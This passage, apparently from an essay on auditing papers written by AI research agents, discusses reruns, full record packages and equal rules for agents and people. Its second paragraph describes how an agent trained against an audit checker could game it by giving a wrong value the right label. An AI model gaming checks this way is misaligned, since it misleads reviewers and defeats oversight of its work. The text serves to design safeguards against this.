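so it would repeat at least one false result 43% of the time. With ten reruns, the chance rises to 70%. If even one run is too expensive, the venue can only check the records and test the saved model.

Developers might also train agents to satisfy the checker. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent will exploit any reward it can earn without doing the underlying work. The checker in *Beyond fabrication*, for example, compares words in the paper with labels in the files, so an agent could learn to give a wrong value the right label. Developers seldom release the exact training reward, but venues could require them to say whether it included an audit tool. Evidence the agent doesn't control, such as computing bills and reruns, would also help, because relabeling a file doesn't change the result of a rerun.

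The last objection is that machines would face stricter rules than people, whose papers have many of the same flaws. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving language models, in which no study with working code could be fully reproduced. But there are reasons to hold agents to stricter rules. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours on average, far faster than people can review them, and an agent can keep complete records with little extra work. Tang and colleagues also argue that reviewers can't assume good faith when reading AI-generated papers.

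However, a rule only for agents would give authors a reason to hide an agent's work, since only those who admitted it would have to hand over everything. It would be better to require the same package for all computational papers. Venues would then not have to guess whether a person or an agent did the research.
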